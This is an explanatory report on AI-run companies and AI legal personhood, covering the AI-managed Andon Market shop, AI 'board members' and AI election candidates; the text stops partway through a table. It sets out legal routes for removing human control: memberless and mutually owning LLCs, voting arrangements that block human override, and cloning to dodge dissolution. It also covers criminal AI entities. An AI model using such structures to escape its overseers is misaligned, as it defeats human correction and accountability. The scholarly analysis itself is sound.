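# Economic and Political Power of AI-Run Companies and AI Legal Persons

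## What is an AI-run legal entity, and what kinds of power could it hold?

An AI-run entity is a company, or another organisation that can own property and sign contracts, in which an AI system makes the decisions, regardless of who legally owns it. Owners have hired managers to run companies for centuries, but now the manager may be software. Since 2025, a few startups have put AI systems in charge of shops and small firms, and politicians in Delaware and Argentina have proposed types of company designed for AI management. Critics fear that such entities could gain wealth and political influence at the expense of voters and human-controlled firms.

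An imaginary company sells kitchenware. An AI system chooses the stock, bargains with suppliers, sets the prices, and interviews and pays the warehouse staff. When a supplier ships cracked bowls and refuses a refund, the AI instructs a law firm and the company sues. A person signed the founding papers two years ago and has hardly looked at the business since.

An AI agent named Luna already runs a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market. Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, signed a three-year lease on the shop and gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and an instruction to make a profit (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Luna, which uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 model, designed the brand, picked the goods, set prices and opening hours and hired the staff. It also deals with the vendors, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't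 have to* (2026). *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice on the shop's blog, describes making dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, and appealing to "the Board" when something goes wrong.

The shop still relies on people at Andon Labs, though, which formally employs the workers on guaranteed pay. In August 2026 the shop dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The conversation logs show that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but failed to apply it. Andon Labs staff stepped in and told Luna to look up its own rules. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

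Andon Market has not provided an example of a lawsuit. Early in 2026, what looked like an AI agent's suit against a human appeared around Moltbook, a website where AI agents post to one another. Artificial Lawyer's *Moltbook* (2026) pointed out that an agent on its own has no legal personhood. A court needs a claimant that exists in law, such as the kitchenware company rather than its AI, so an AI that wants to trade or sue needs to act through a company.

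### Persons, owners and managers

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Human beings are natural persons, and companies are another kind of legal person. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) write in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that the law recognises natural persons, who exist anyway, but creates the other kind, which a legislature can also abolish. In their example, when a country grants a river personhood, the new legal person is strictly an organisation of people with rights and duties concerning the river, and the river itself remains a thing. Similarly, forming a company for an AI to run creates a legal person, but that person is the company, not the AI.

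Shareholders own a company. They put in money, elect the directors, and receive any dividends, along with whatever is left when the company closes. The directors make up the company's board. They set its strategy and owe it duties of care and loyalty. Officers, such as the chief executive, run the company day to day, and in the United States the board appoints them. British law also counts directors as officers, and German public companies have separate management and supervisory boards. In a small firm, one person often fills every role. A limited liability company (LLC), a common American form, has "members" instead of shareholders and does not need a board.

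These titles describe who has the authority to decide, but someone else may make the decisions. De facto control means making an entity's decisions in practice without holding the legal position that goes with them. A retired founder has de facto control if their children run the firm exactly as the founder tells them to, and an AI system can have it in the same way.

Limited liability means that a company's owners do not pay its debts beyond what they invested. Suppose Andon Labs had put its shop into a separate company with $100,000 in it, and a falling shelf then caused a customer $300,000 in harm. The customer could take whatever the company still had. Andon Labs would lose its stake and owe nothing more, unless a court found that the lab itself had been careless or that the separate company was a sham.

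Engineers and lawyers mean different things by "agent". To engineers, an AI agent is a system that can plan and act towards a goal with little or no human oversight. To lawyers, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another, the principal, who is responsible for what the agent does in that role. *Principals* (D'Souza, 2026) describes a Canadian case that involved both meanings. In 2022 a customer asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, and the chatbot wrongly said the discount could be claimed after the flight. The airline denied responsibility before a tribunal in British Columbia. The tribunal member said the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and ordered the airline to pay. D'Souza, who founded an AI company and has an interest in the matter, concludes that business will need AI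 systems that can be principals themselves.

### Four ways to set up the same business

The kitchenware company could have the same AI, the same warehouse and the same customers under four quite different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who takes the profit | Who answers for harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Human-run firm that uses AI | People, with AI advising or carrying out their instructions | The human owners | The company, and any person at fault |
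| (b) Human-fronted entity | The AI; a human director or owner approves | The human owners | The company, and perhaps the human who approved |
| (c) Ownerless entity | The AI | Nobody outside; the money stays in the entity | The entity, up to what it holds |
| (d) AI as a legal person | The AI | The AI | The AI, up to what it holds |

The human-run firm is the ordinary case today, and courts have had little trouble with it. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* cites the American law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who reason that AI agents have no intentions, so responsibility goes to the people or companies they act for. In 2024 a federal court in California let a discrimination case go ahead against Workday, whose software screens job applicants, reasoning that both the software's maker and the employer using it could be liable. The court did not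 decide the claim, but its ruling, like the Canadian one, points towards holding firms responsible.

A human-fronted entity has the same paperwork as a human-run firm, but its human director or owner approves decisions made by an AI, and may do so after a careful reading or with a click. *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC*, an advertisement from the financial-services company Meow, offers a structure that could easily become human-fronted. Each agent gets its own LLC, bank account and card within fifteen minutes, the operator's parent company owns 100 percent of the LLC, and the agent sends its revenue to the parent. A firm can also become human-fronted gradually. *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (Gil, 2026) reports that Skyfall AI, another startup, wants to buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million and let its AI take over pricing, marketing, finance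 and operations while human involvement shrinks. No paperwork has to change when the last human stops checking the AI's decisions. Andon Market seems to be human-fronted on most days, but human-run on the day of the dismissal.

An ownerless entity has no human owner or member, so nobody outside it is entitled to its profits. German and Dutch foundations also have no owners, and some hold large businesses, but human boards run them for purposes set by human founders. If an AI replaced the board, the profits would stay in the entity, and the AI could spend or reinvest them. Some American legal scholars think state LLC statutes already permit ownerless AI-run entities, while others disagree.

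A customer injured by an AI-run entity can recover only what the entity holds, since there is no parent company to pursue. In *Should AIs be people too?*, written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against AI personhood, Brakel (2026) warns that a firm could set up an AI entity to take risks the firm would not take in its own name, and let it fail when things go wrong. Firms can already do much of this with a thinly funded subsidiary, but with an AI entity there may be no human manager whose recklessness a court could punish. Copying adds to the problem, because dissolving one company does not affect a copy of its software at work in another. In *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, Markovic (2026) reports two researchers' warning that such companies could keep corporate rights and escape accountability by cloning themselves.

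Nobody has yet made an AI system a legal person in its own right. Alexander and colleagues surveyed the law in 2025 and found that AI systems count as objects wherever lawmakers or courts have ruled on the matter. Most of the 2026 proposals would not change that. Under Delaware's plan for an "artificial intelligence company", an AI agent would manage the company's daily affairs, but the company would own the property and appear in court (Quinn 2026; Fortune 2026). Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has suggested similar "non-human corporations".

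If a legislature did grant AI legal personhood, it would have to choose which rights to include. *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI* (2024), by the former federal judge Katherine Forrest, shows that personhood in American law has always come in degrees: some human beings have had fewer rights than others, and "fictional" corporations have had many. Brakel separates a "thin" personhood, the power to own, contract and sue, from a "thick" one that adds political rights, and describes companies as thin persons without the vote or free speech. American companies cannot vote, but they do have free speech rights, which cover spending on elections. *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees* (Davis, 2026) quotes the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, who lists rights that an algorithm could exercise through a company it controls, including privacy, property and the right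 "to spend money on political campaigns". An AI would not need thick personhood to exercise these rights.

### Economic and political power

Economic power means command over assets, a large share of a market, or other people's dependence on what the holder does. Assets and market share show up in accounts, but dependence often does not, and many people can depend on a firm with few employees. By Davis's figures, the American delivery company DoorDash has 23,700 employees and eight million couriers who are not employees, about 340 couriers per employee. Software on such platforms handles hiring, pay and firing. Ride-hailing apps may offer two drivers in the same car park different fees for the same trip, and on some American nursing apps nurses compete for shifts by bidding down their own hourly rate. Davis expects an AI-run company to take these practices to the limit, paying each worker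 the lowest wage that worker will accept and charging each customer the highest price that customer will pay.

That forecast may be right, but the examples come from companies that people run. They show that software can hold power over the income of millions, but not that an AI in charge would use that power more harshly. The one dismissal at Andon Market is mild evidence against the idea that it would. Luna gave the worker warnings and arranged extra training for months, and Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thought a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner. One shop is very little evidence, though, especially since Luna was lenient partly because it failed to apply its own policy.

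Political power is influence over what governments do. An entity can lobby officials directly or pay others to do so. It can spend money on elections, either by contributing to a candidate or, in American terms, by making independent expenditures, which are not coordinated with the candidate. It can try to persuade the public through advertising, news or conversation. It can also hold office and make public decisions itself.

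Wealth most obviously helps with lobbying and elections, but persuasion may need less of it than before. Brakel observes that speech takes a person time and effort but takes an AI system almost none, so AI systems with a right to free speech could swamp public debate. Forrest, who is far more open to rights for AI, has a similar worry about unlimited speech rights and mass manipulation. Economic and political power also don't always go together. A pension fund may own billions and barely lobby, while a campaign group with few assets may change a law.

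Lobbying by the companies that build AI is a separate issue from the power of AI-run entities. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration told Anthropic to fix a security weakness in its models or withdraw them, after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, telephoned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Anthropic was then worth $965 billion on paper. People made that call, received it and acted on it. Influence of this sort raises an old problem about rich companies and the people who run them. It would become a problem of AI-run entities only if an AI developer's executives came to approve whatever their own systems recommended, which would make the developer a very large human-fronted entity.

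### The legal label or the decision-maker

If the danger of AI-run companies lies in who makes the decisions, a ban on AI legal personhood would leave most of it in place. The kitchenware company can already lobby and sue as an ordinary company, and the person named in the register need not make its decisions. Much of the public argument still concerns legal personhood. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, in a passage that Brakel quotes, fears that granting it to AI would produce immensely successful corporations that lobby and sue while "there is no human behind".

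The legal label still matters, however, because the owner of a human-fronted company can dismiss the AI, empty the bank account or sell the business at any time. Nobody has that right over an AI that is a legal person, and perhaps nobody has it over an ownerless entity. How much this matters depends on whether owners would ever use the right, and an owner who is getting rich from the AI's decisions has little reason to. The economics, politics and law of AI-run entities therefore share an uncertainty about whether the danger comes from the legal label or from who makes the decisions. Legislatures can address a danger that comes from the label by refusing personhood, but otherwise they need rules based on who actually controls the entity, which is much harder to see.

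## Can an AI control a company without being a legal person?

An AI can already control a company in practice, because a human owner is free to do whatever the AI recommends. For more than a decade, American lawyers have argued about whether the owner can then leave, so that the company has no owner and the AI alone controls it.

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, started the argument with an essay about Bitcoin, *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). Banks open accounts for people and companies, but anyone who holds the right digital key can spend bitcoins, and a program can hold a key. Bayern imagined software that operates a network of vending machines. It pays people in bitcoins to install and fill the machines, checks that they have done so, and keeps the takings. But the software still needs a legal person to act through,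 and he thought the American LLC could be one.

### A company with no members

An LLC's members govern it through an operating agreement, a private contract that can allocate decisions almost however they like. They can agree to follow a formula or a program, and businesses already let software determine legal obligations. In *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (Cambridge Blog, 2021), Bayern mentions a colleague who was due a pay rise through a bulk computer process. Possibly no human knew the amount, yet the rise was binding. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, Burri and colleagues, 2017) generalizes this to the principle that an operating agreement can adopt the output of any physical system as the company's own act. The system need not be intelligent, so long as a court can establish what its output was.

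Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the construction in four steps. For the imaginary kitchenware company they would go like this:

1. The founder registers an LLC with a state and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does what the AI determines.
3. The founder transfers to the company the machines the AI runs on and any intellectual property in the software.
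4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the company with no members.

The transfer in step 3 gives the AI an owner on record. Fagan (2026) notes in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* that property law lets someone else acquire an abandoned thing whose owner nobody can trace. An AI whose founder walked away might be open to such a claim. The company also needs a way to respond to lawsuits, since a defendant that never answers loses by default. The founder could hire a lawyer in advance with authority only to defend the company.

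Some lawyers doubt that a promise to follow software is definite enough to enforce, but American courts enforce vaguer agreements. Most of the dispute concerns step 4. More than twenty states have based their LLC laws on a model statute, the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act. Under its section 701(a)(3), a company dissolves after "90 consecutive days during which the company has no members". A company can temporarily have no members for ordinary reasons. Bayern gives the example of a family company whose last surviving parent dies, and whose children then have thirty days to decide whether to join.

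The model statute also lists rules that an operating agreement cannot change. The list includes some of the grounds on which a court can dissolve a company, but not the 90-day rule. An official comment on the 2013 revision confirms that the section's rules on dissolution are defaults, except for those on dissolution by a court or by the state's administrators. A founder could therefore write an agreement that extends the 90 days to 100 years or removes the limit. New York's statute is similarly flexible. Bayern (2019) points out in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that it gives a memberless company 180 days "or such other period" as the operating agreement provides. Virginia's statute has no default limit.

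Only one state would need to allow memberless LLCs for them to operate in other states, because American courts generally apply the law of the state where a company is registered to its internal governance. A memberless LLC formed in Virginia, for example, could do business in California under Virginia's membership rules.

### Two companies that own each other

A founder who doubts the argument about the 90 days can avoid relying on it by forming two LLCs, A and B, each with an operating agreement that lets the AI make the company's decisions. A then admits B as a member, B admits A, and the founder withdraws from both. Each company now has exactly one member, the other company, so the 90-day period for memberless companies never starts, and no human owns either one.

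The trick would be harder to carry out with ordinary corporations. In Delaware, where many American corporations register, a subsidiary cannot vote the shares it holds in its parent, because directors could otherwise use those shares to keep themselves in office. LLC statutes usually have no such rule, and neither LLC needs to vote anyway when both operating agreements already leave decisions to the AI.

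Some who doubt the memberless LLC find the paired version more convincing. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, calls the claim about memberless companies "questionable" under both New York's statute and the model statute, but accepts that a pair of LLCs satisfies the requirement to have a member. Matthew Scherer, the main critic of the memberless LLC, wrote that he saw no provision that would obviously prevent the paired version.

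### Would a court allow it?

Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, argues that courts would reject Bayern's reading of the statutes. New York defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so on Scherer's view a company stops being an LLC when its last member leaves. The statutes also consistently assign management to members or managers, and New York's refers to a manager as "him or her", which Scherer takes as a sign that the legislature wanted humans in ultimate control.

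Bayern's reading fits the wording better. New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and a later section of the same law provides for companies that have lost all their members. The pronoun is weak evidence, since companies have managed other companies in New York for decades. The drafters of the model statute also deliberately allowed "shelf" companies, which someone forms without members and keeps until a buyer wants one.

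The purpose of these provisions poses a harder problem for his argument. They cover a shelf company that doesn't yet have its first member, and a family company whose member has died and not yet been replaced. Neither is meant to trade for fifty years without members. A judge who considered the purpose of the 90-day limit might well decide that an operating agreement can extend it but not remove it altogether.

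German scholars have debated since 1915 what happens when a limited liability company (GmbH) loses its last member, for instance by inheriting its own shares. A few think the company can continue permanently. According to Bayern and colleagues, the prevailing opinion is that it can exist only for a transitional period before it dissolves. One reason is that a company without members has nobody to make its decisions, an objection that would be weaker if an AI were in charge. Another is that a permanent memberless company would let founders evade the law of foundations, which putting an AI in charge would not prevent.

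Scherer argues more broadly that a company run by software for nobody is an absurd result, and that courts avoid reading statutes in ways that produce absurd results. Bayern replies that the one-person company also once looked like a loophole and is now commonplace. By 2018, Vermont already allowed LLCs to use blockchain technology, the kind of shared digital ledger behind Bitcoin, for all or part of their governance. Reyes (2021) reports in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* that several states had recently changed their laws to accommodate businesses operated entirely through code. However, allowing code to govern a company falls some way short of allowing a company to have no owners.

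The timing of a lawsuit would favour the AI. In one of Bayern's examples, a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover who is behind the company and go to court. Bayern argues that it would be unjust to give the seller back the house as well as the price, and that the neighbours have suffered no wrong that the law recognises. This is a good argument for letting the sale stand, but a judge could do that and still order the company to close. The challenge would also probably come from someone like the supplier whom the kitchenware company sued over cracked bowls, rather than from a neighbour. The supplier would have every reason to argue that the company had ceased to exist.

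A dissolved company continues to exist while it sells its assets and pays its debts, which may take years, and it can sue during that time. Bayern thinks an algorithm could control the company even at this stage. That may be true, but a company in that position exists to shut down, so it would be poorly suited to accumulating wealth.

A court might also treat the founder's withdrawal as a sham, particularly if the founder kept adjusting the software or collecting the money. American courts have occasionally looked at the facts to decide who owned a corporation that had never issued shares, and LoPucki worries that a founder's creditors or heirs could use such rulings to take over the AI's company. The proposed remedy is to have another company act as the founder, renounce all its rights and then dissolve, so that nobody is left with a claim. That may defeat a claim to ownership, but if a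 person kept giving the orders, the entity would still have a human controller.

A founder who withdraws can still be liable for what they did beforehand. Limited liability does not protect people from claims over their own wrongs, and Bayern accepts that someone who negligently launched a dangerous system could still have to pay for the damage.

These arguments remain theoretical. Neither Bayern nor LoPucki names an ownerless AI-run LLC in operation or a court ruling on one, and in 2019 Bayern still described both as future events. PBS's *Could an artificial intelligence be considered a person under the law?* likewise says that what the AI gains from the two-company version depends on courts upholding it. The closest to an official test is LoPucki's BA 230 Corporation, which he registered in Delaware with a certificate stating that it would have no board of directors and that an LLC would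 manage it. The state granted the charter, but this tested only the paperwork, with no AI involved, and a registry's acceptance does not bind a judge.

An ownerless company could also exist without anybody noticing. The model statute requires a public filing with the company's name, address and agent for receiving legal papers, but the operating agreement stays private. Someone willing to lie could name a member who has no real role. So the lack of such companies in public records is weak evidence that nobody has tried to create one. The AI-run businesses that have sought publicity, such as Andon Market, have ordinary companies behind them.

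### Entities without human controllers

LoPucki, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, sees Bayern's construction as a warning. He defines an algorithmic entity as one where an algorithm makes the decisions without human participation and the algorithm's creator can no longer modify it. A company run by the kitchenware AI would not qualify if its founder kept the password, because the founder could still modify the AI.

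Bayern limits his claim to thin personhood and treats constitutional rights as a separate matter. LoPucki does not think the two can be separated so easily. An algorithm in control of an American company would also exercise the company's constitutional rights, which include equal protection and freedom from unreasonable searches as well as campaign spending.

An AI that controls one LLC could also pass these powers on, because a company can form other companies. It could register a second LLC and put another algorithm in charge of it. Bayern had compared legal personhood to fire, which anyone who has it can give to others, and saw this as an advantage, but LoPucki considers it one of the dangers. Registration takes an hour in some states and costs as little as $70 in others. A human fraudster who wants ten separate companies has to find ten trustworthy people to run them, or run them all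 personally and risk a court treating them as one, whereas an AI needs only copies of its own software.

Bayern admits that giving away a profitable business looks counterintuitive, but suggests that some founders would do it for the technical challenge, or because they want a service that charges its customers no more than it costs. LoPucki adds darker motives. Terrorists might want a fund-raiser that nobody can arrest. A rich person might want to manipulate descendants after death in ways that inheritance law forbids. Someone planning a crime might tell the AI only to maximise profits, hoping to escape blame because a prosecutor would struggle to prove that the founder intended what the AI later did.

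He expects algorithmic entities to prosper "first and most" in crime, terrorism and other antisocial activity, because their comparative advantage is greatest there. Honest managers of a lawful business do not expect to go to prison, so replacing them with an AI does little to reduce legal risk. For people running a criminal business, prison is one of the main dangers, and an AI does not face it. He suggests that such an entity might broker assassinations, matching killers with customers from behind an anonymous LLC and laundering its fees through a string of shell companies.

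A program can steal money without a legal entity, but it can do little with the money. LoPucki imagines an algorithm that encrypts people's files and collects a ransom in bitcoins. Without a legal entity, it cannot lease an office, open a bank account or go to court. It could pretend to be a human being, but inventing a person is fraud, and someone may eventually ask to meet them. A company would hide the algorithm legally, and people are used to a company sending different employees to meetings.

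The argument is persuasive about motive but weaker about opportunity. The police can catch the person who carries out the killing and the employees who open the accounts and attend the meetings. Criminals also usually want to keep their profits, and an ownerless entity gives them none unless its founder has arranged for payments, which investigators could follow. LoPucki claims that nothing can deter an AI, but he means that threats cannot turn it from its goals. He allows that they may turn it from particular ways of pursuing them, so an AI that wants money has good reason to avoid methods that lead to fines and confiscation. The most worrying AI is one whose founder gave it a destructive purpose. LoPucki's prediction rests on an argument about incentives, and he offers no case of an entity without human controllers committing a crime.

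### The owner who always says yes

Most people who want an AI to run a company can use a human-fronted entity. A person fills any office that the law requires somebody to hold. The owners may take advice from any source, and their approval turns the AI's proposal into a valid company decision. This arrangement does not require a judge to accept an unusual reading of a dissolution clause. Statutes that refuse personhood to AI, such as the Idaho and Utah laws that *Legal Personhood of Potential People* examines, do not prevent it, because the only legal persons involved are the human and the company. As Bayern observes, a single cooperating human is enough to authorise software that is autonomous in practice.

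The human need not take any interest in the business, either. Firms in offshore financial centres, and in many other countries, supply nominee directors, who sit on a company's board and do as its real owner tells them. LoPucki quotes a standard contract under which the director acts "only under the express written instructions" of the shareholder behind the company. He also cites a newspaper investigation that found two people each listed as a director of more than 4,000 companies. A director working 2,000 hours a year could give each of those companies less than half an hour. A nominee like that could front for an AI in the same way.

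Directors who simply obey an AI's orders are usually breaking the law, since almost every country requires them to act in what they believe to be the company's best interests. But they owe that duty to the company, and a sole owner who is happy with the AI's results is unlikely to have the company sue its director. British law also has a category for whoever is really in charge, the "shadow director", defined as "a person" whose instructions the directors are accustomed to follow. An AI is not a legal person, so on its face the definition doesn't cover it.

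Under this arrangement the owner can always take the company back, so Bayern considers a single friendly owner a fragile basis for an autonomous system. He suggests making interference difficult. Four supporters of the project could all remain members and agree that only a unanimous vote can override the AI. In a more elaborate version, the founder recruits 1,000 strangers as members for a small fee each, requires 990 of them to agree to any change, and pays twenty of them to vote no every time. The company then has many human members, but they cannot override the AI. A court can dissolve a deadlocked LLC if a member asks, but courts seldom do, and the members could promise in advance not to ask.

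An AI might also control an organisation without the help of a director or a friendly owner. Some organisations let anyone who holds their digital tokens vote on decisions, and software can hold tokens. *Legal Personhood Corporate Ownership and Formation*, an online essay, calls this "legal personality by proxy", but concedes that there is not yet a clear link between such voting rights and legal personality.

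Bayern concludes that ownerless entities add nothing new if an AI needs only one willing human to control a company. LoPucki disagrees, because even a very unscrupulous person will refuse to do some things and fears prison, and recruiting one takes longer than copying software. He is right about an owner who reads what the AI sends. But a nominee with thousands of directorships will not stop anything, because scruples have no effect on someone who does not know what is happening. Fear of prison might do more, because nominees would have a reason to start reading if they expected prosecutors to hold them responsible for whatever they signed.

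## Can an AI be a company director or hold public office?

No AI system can lawfully be a company director in Delaware, the United Kingdom or Kazakhstan, and election law likewise reserves public office for human citizens. Company law usually requires a human name on the register, which is why there is a market for nominee directors. Companies and politicians have still announced AI directors, AI candidates and an AI minister. In each case a human or a company held whatever legal power came with the title, though there is some doubt about one board seat in Kazakhstan.

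### Why directors have to be human

Section 141 of Delaware's corporation law, in the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, puts a corporation under the direction of a board and requires each director to be "a natural person". California and Nevada have the same requirement, according to California Corporate & Securities Law's *Why Your Next Director Might Not Be An LLC*, and Nevada adds a minimum age of 18. As that title suggests, the rule mostly came up for lawyers when a client wanted to put a company on a board, but it also excludes software.

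Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human, but the same section of its law lets a corporation have no directors. The founders can write a certificate that gives the board's powers to some other "person or persons", and a company counts as a person. LoPucki's BA 230 Corporation, for example, had an LLC in place of a board.

British law is looser about who sits on a board. Section 155 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires at least one director to be a natural person but allows any legal person to fill the other seats. The Law Society of Scotland's *Corporate directors* calls the regime liberal by international standards and notes that overseas companies can be directors too. An American LLC that has promised to follow an AI's decisions could therefore apparently join a British board, as long as at least one other director was human. In 2015 Parliament added section 156A to the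 Act, which would require every director to be human, with limited exceptions. Gateley's *Directors disqualification and corporate directors* explains that ministers had still not brought the section into force when they announced new plans to use it. About two years later, Sykes, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *Corporate Governance 2025*, still expected the ban "in the near future".

In Kazakhstan, a civil-law country, a board member "may only be a natural person" under Article 54(1) of the law on joint-stock companies, as quoted in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (Ospanov, 2025). The exception is a financial centre in Astana with its own legal system, where a company can be a director.

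The argument for human directors is that directors handle other people's money. Lumen Learning's business-law textbook calls a director a fiduciary, someone who holds power for another's benefit. Directors owe duties of care and loyalty, and can be personally liable for breaching them. If a director takes a bribe to approve a bad purchase, the company can sue for the loss, and in many countries a court can ban the director from running companies. The threat of these penalties is also supposed to make directors read their board papers. Software has no savings or career for the penalties to threaten.

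Daeenabi, in a note for the *Hastings Law Journal*, argues that American companies should at least have the option of appointing AI directors alongside humans and organisations. Daeenabi thinks the rule that directors must be natural persons fits poorly with freedom of contract, and that many of the reasons for it are historical. The liability argument for the rule is weaker because directors rarely pay damages themselves. Delaware lets a corporation's certificate of incorporation excuse directors from paying damages for mere carelessness, and most large companies buy insurance for their boards. A company could presumably insure against an AI's mistakes too.

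Disloyalty is harder to deal with this way. Delaware does not let companies excuse it, because a director who betrays the company does so by choice. Suppose an AI director steadily favoured suppliers that bought services from its developer. The developer would have the conflict of interest, but it has no seat on the board and owes the company none of a director's duties. A rule allowing AI directors would have to assign those duties to someone, and the developer and the shareholders who chose the system would each have reasons to say the other should bear them.

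### Four announced "AI directors"

VITAL, a program that scanned data on life-science companies and recommended investments, was the first AI to be called a company director. In May 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong firm that invests in treatments for age-related disease, announced that it acknowledged VITAL "as an equal member of its Board of Directors". The press release appears in *Talk About Board Diversity! An Artificial Intelligence Director!* (2014), a critical blog post. Business Insider's *A Venture Capital Firm Just Named An Algorithm To Its Board* described VITAL as the sixth board member, with a vote on each investment, and quoted the firm's Charles Groome, who said the aim was "to draw attention" to developing it as an independent decision maker.

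Hong Kong lets companies as well as humans be directors, but a program is neither, so VITAL's vote had no legal standing. According to AICD's *Alan Finkel AO on robo-directors and artificial general intelligence*, however, the human directors agreed not to invest without its approval. This gave VITAL a veto over the firm's main business for as long as the humans kept to the agreement, though they remained the directors and answered for each investment. Five years later, Landenberger (2019), in *At the crossroads of people and technology*, reported that the firm, which had built its publicity around VITAL, credited the program with making better decisions than its human colleagues.

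NetDragon Websoft, a games developer listed in Hong Kong, made an "AI-powered virtual humanoid robot" called Tang Yu its rotating chief executive in 2022 (Cheng, 2022, *AI-powered 'boss', staff getting along thanks to HK-listed enterprise*). Tang Yu never had a board vote, which a chief executive has only if he or she is also a director. NetDragon's stock-exchange filing of April 2023 lists two humans, Liu Luyuan and Lau Hak Kin, as authorised representatives, the people through whom a listed company deals with the exchange. In April 2024, a company press release still called Tang Yu the rotating chief executive while announcing an award for "China's Best Virtual Employee of the Year" (NetDragon, 2024). "Employee" is closer to Tang Yu's legal position than "chief executive", though it still overstates it.

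In February 2024, International Holding Company (IHC), an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, created what the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Artificial Intelligence Board Observer appointed by International Holding Board of Directors* called a "non-voting board observer position" for an AI system named Aiden Insight. Its tasks included risk assessment and compliance monitoring (Fortune, 2024). It first took part in a board meeting on 6 May 2024. Middle East AI News' *IHC confirms AI board observer as strategic cornerstone* reports that a second version, still an observer, gave the board recommendations at the meeting on the company's results for early 2025.

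Start-ups often have human board observers, since an investor may want to attend board meetings without taking on a director's duties. *Board Observers*, a law review article, describes their role as "control without formal control". Making an AI an observer avoids the legal difficulties of making it a director, since no statute requires observers to be human. Only the directors can vote or be sued. They decide how much to rely on the observer, and outsiders have little way of knowing how much they do.

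The hard case is SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence), an AI system on the board of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna. The fund holds the state's stakes in oil, mining, railways and power. The government, its only shareholder, elected SKAI to the board on 26 September 2025. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) presented the system as an independent digital member "with voting rights". It runs on a Kazakh language model and draws on the board's decisions since 2008. Fergana, a news site covering Central Asia, wondered whether the appointment was a publicity stunt.

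Ospanov, a lawyer at the Kazakh firm Unicase, doubts that board decisions made with SKAI are safe from challenge. The obvious problem is Article 54(1), which restricts who can be a director. When an association of minority shareholders asked about it, the fund cited its own special statute, under which the sole shareholder elects the board. Ospanov answers that this determines who chooses the directors but doesn't change who can be one. Article 54(1) also forbids directors to delegate their work. A human has to load SKAI's papers and, if the board votes by post, sign the ballot, which begins to look like delegation. This matters because 16 of the board's 21 meetings in 2025 were absentee meetings, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*.

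Very few people could take this to court. Kazakh law lets a director challenge a board decision if he or she missed the meeting or voted against, and lets a shareholder do so if the decision harmed the shareholder or the company. The fund's sole shareholder is the government, which elected both SKAI and the human directors. Outside investors have the most reason to worry, but they fall into neither group. Ospanov advises them to get a written promise of compensation in case a court annuls a decision.

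SKAI took part in six of the seven board meetings held between its election and the end of the year. The board decides by simple majority and had six human members for most of that time, so SKAI's vote could have broken any three-to-three tie among them. The fund publishes attendance, which does not show whether that happened or how SKAI voted.

The fund's own documents describe SKAI inconsistently. It announced SKAI as an independent director, but Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, a page of its sustainability report, lists four independent directors, all human. HKEXnews' *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, a draft prospectus for the state railway, calls SKAI "an additional member on a pilot basis". When a new human director joined in 2026, the stock exchange notice, KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026), stated that the board now "consists of eight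 people", which is correct only if SKAI is counted. SKAI was still on the fund's list of directors in August 2026. Nobody has made SKAI answerable for anything, so the seven humans and the fund will have to answer if a decision goes wrong.

An AI can also affect a board through the company's shareholders. Fortune's *When AI decides how shareholders vote, boards need to rethink governance* (2026) describes asset managers who use AI to help decide how to vote the shares they hold, including in elections of directors. If the AI misreads a company's filings, a human director may lose votes. The asset manager is probably responsible, but the article warns that boards may have no analyst to call before the vote. AI can have this influence without any appointment or announcement, and the shares involved are worth far more than Deep Knowledge Ventures ever invested.

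### AI candidates and an AI minister

AIs in politics have also been given titles that they do not hold in law. In the British general election of July 2024, Steve Endacott, a businessman, stood as an independent in Brighton Pavilion with an avatar called AI Steve. Under the plan, the avatar would talk with residents at any hour and turn their views into policies, local volunteers would rate the policies, and Endacott would vote in Parliament accordingly. Endacott was the legal candidate and would have been the MP. He came last, with 179 votes.

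Unlike AI Steve, which passed voters' opinions to a politician, VIC (Virtual Integrated Citizen) was meant to make the decisions. Victor Miller, a resident of Cheyenne, Wyoming, built it on OpenAI's ChatGPT and ran for mayor in 2024, promising to carry out whatever VIC chose. Wyoming's secretary of state, Chuck Gray, objected that the law requires a candidate to be a qualified elector, which a chatbot cannot be. Local officials left Miller on the ballot because Miller was a qualified elector. OpenAI then shut off the bot for breaking its rules on political campaigning. Miller won about 3 percent of the vote in the August primary.

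Gray was right about the bot, and it made no difference. The eligibility rules ask about the human whose name is on the form:

| Office | Minimum age | Citizenship | Must be a registered voter? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
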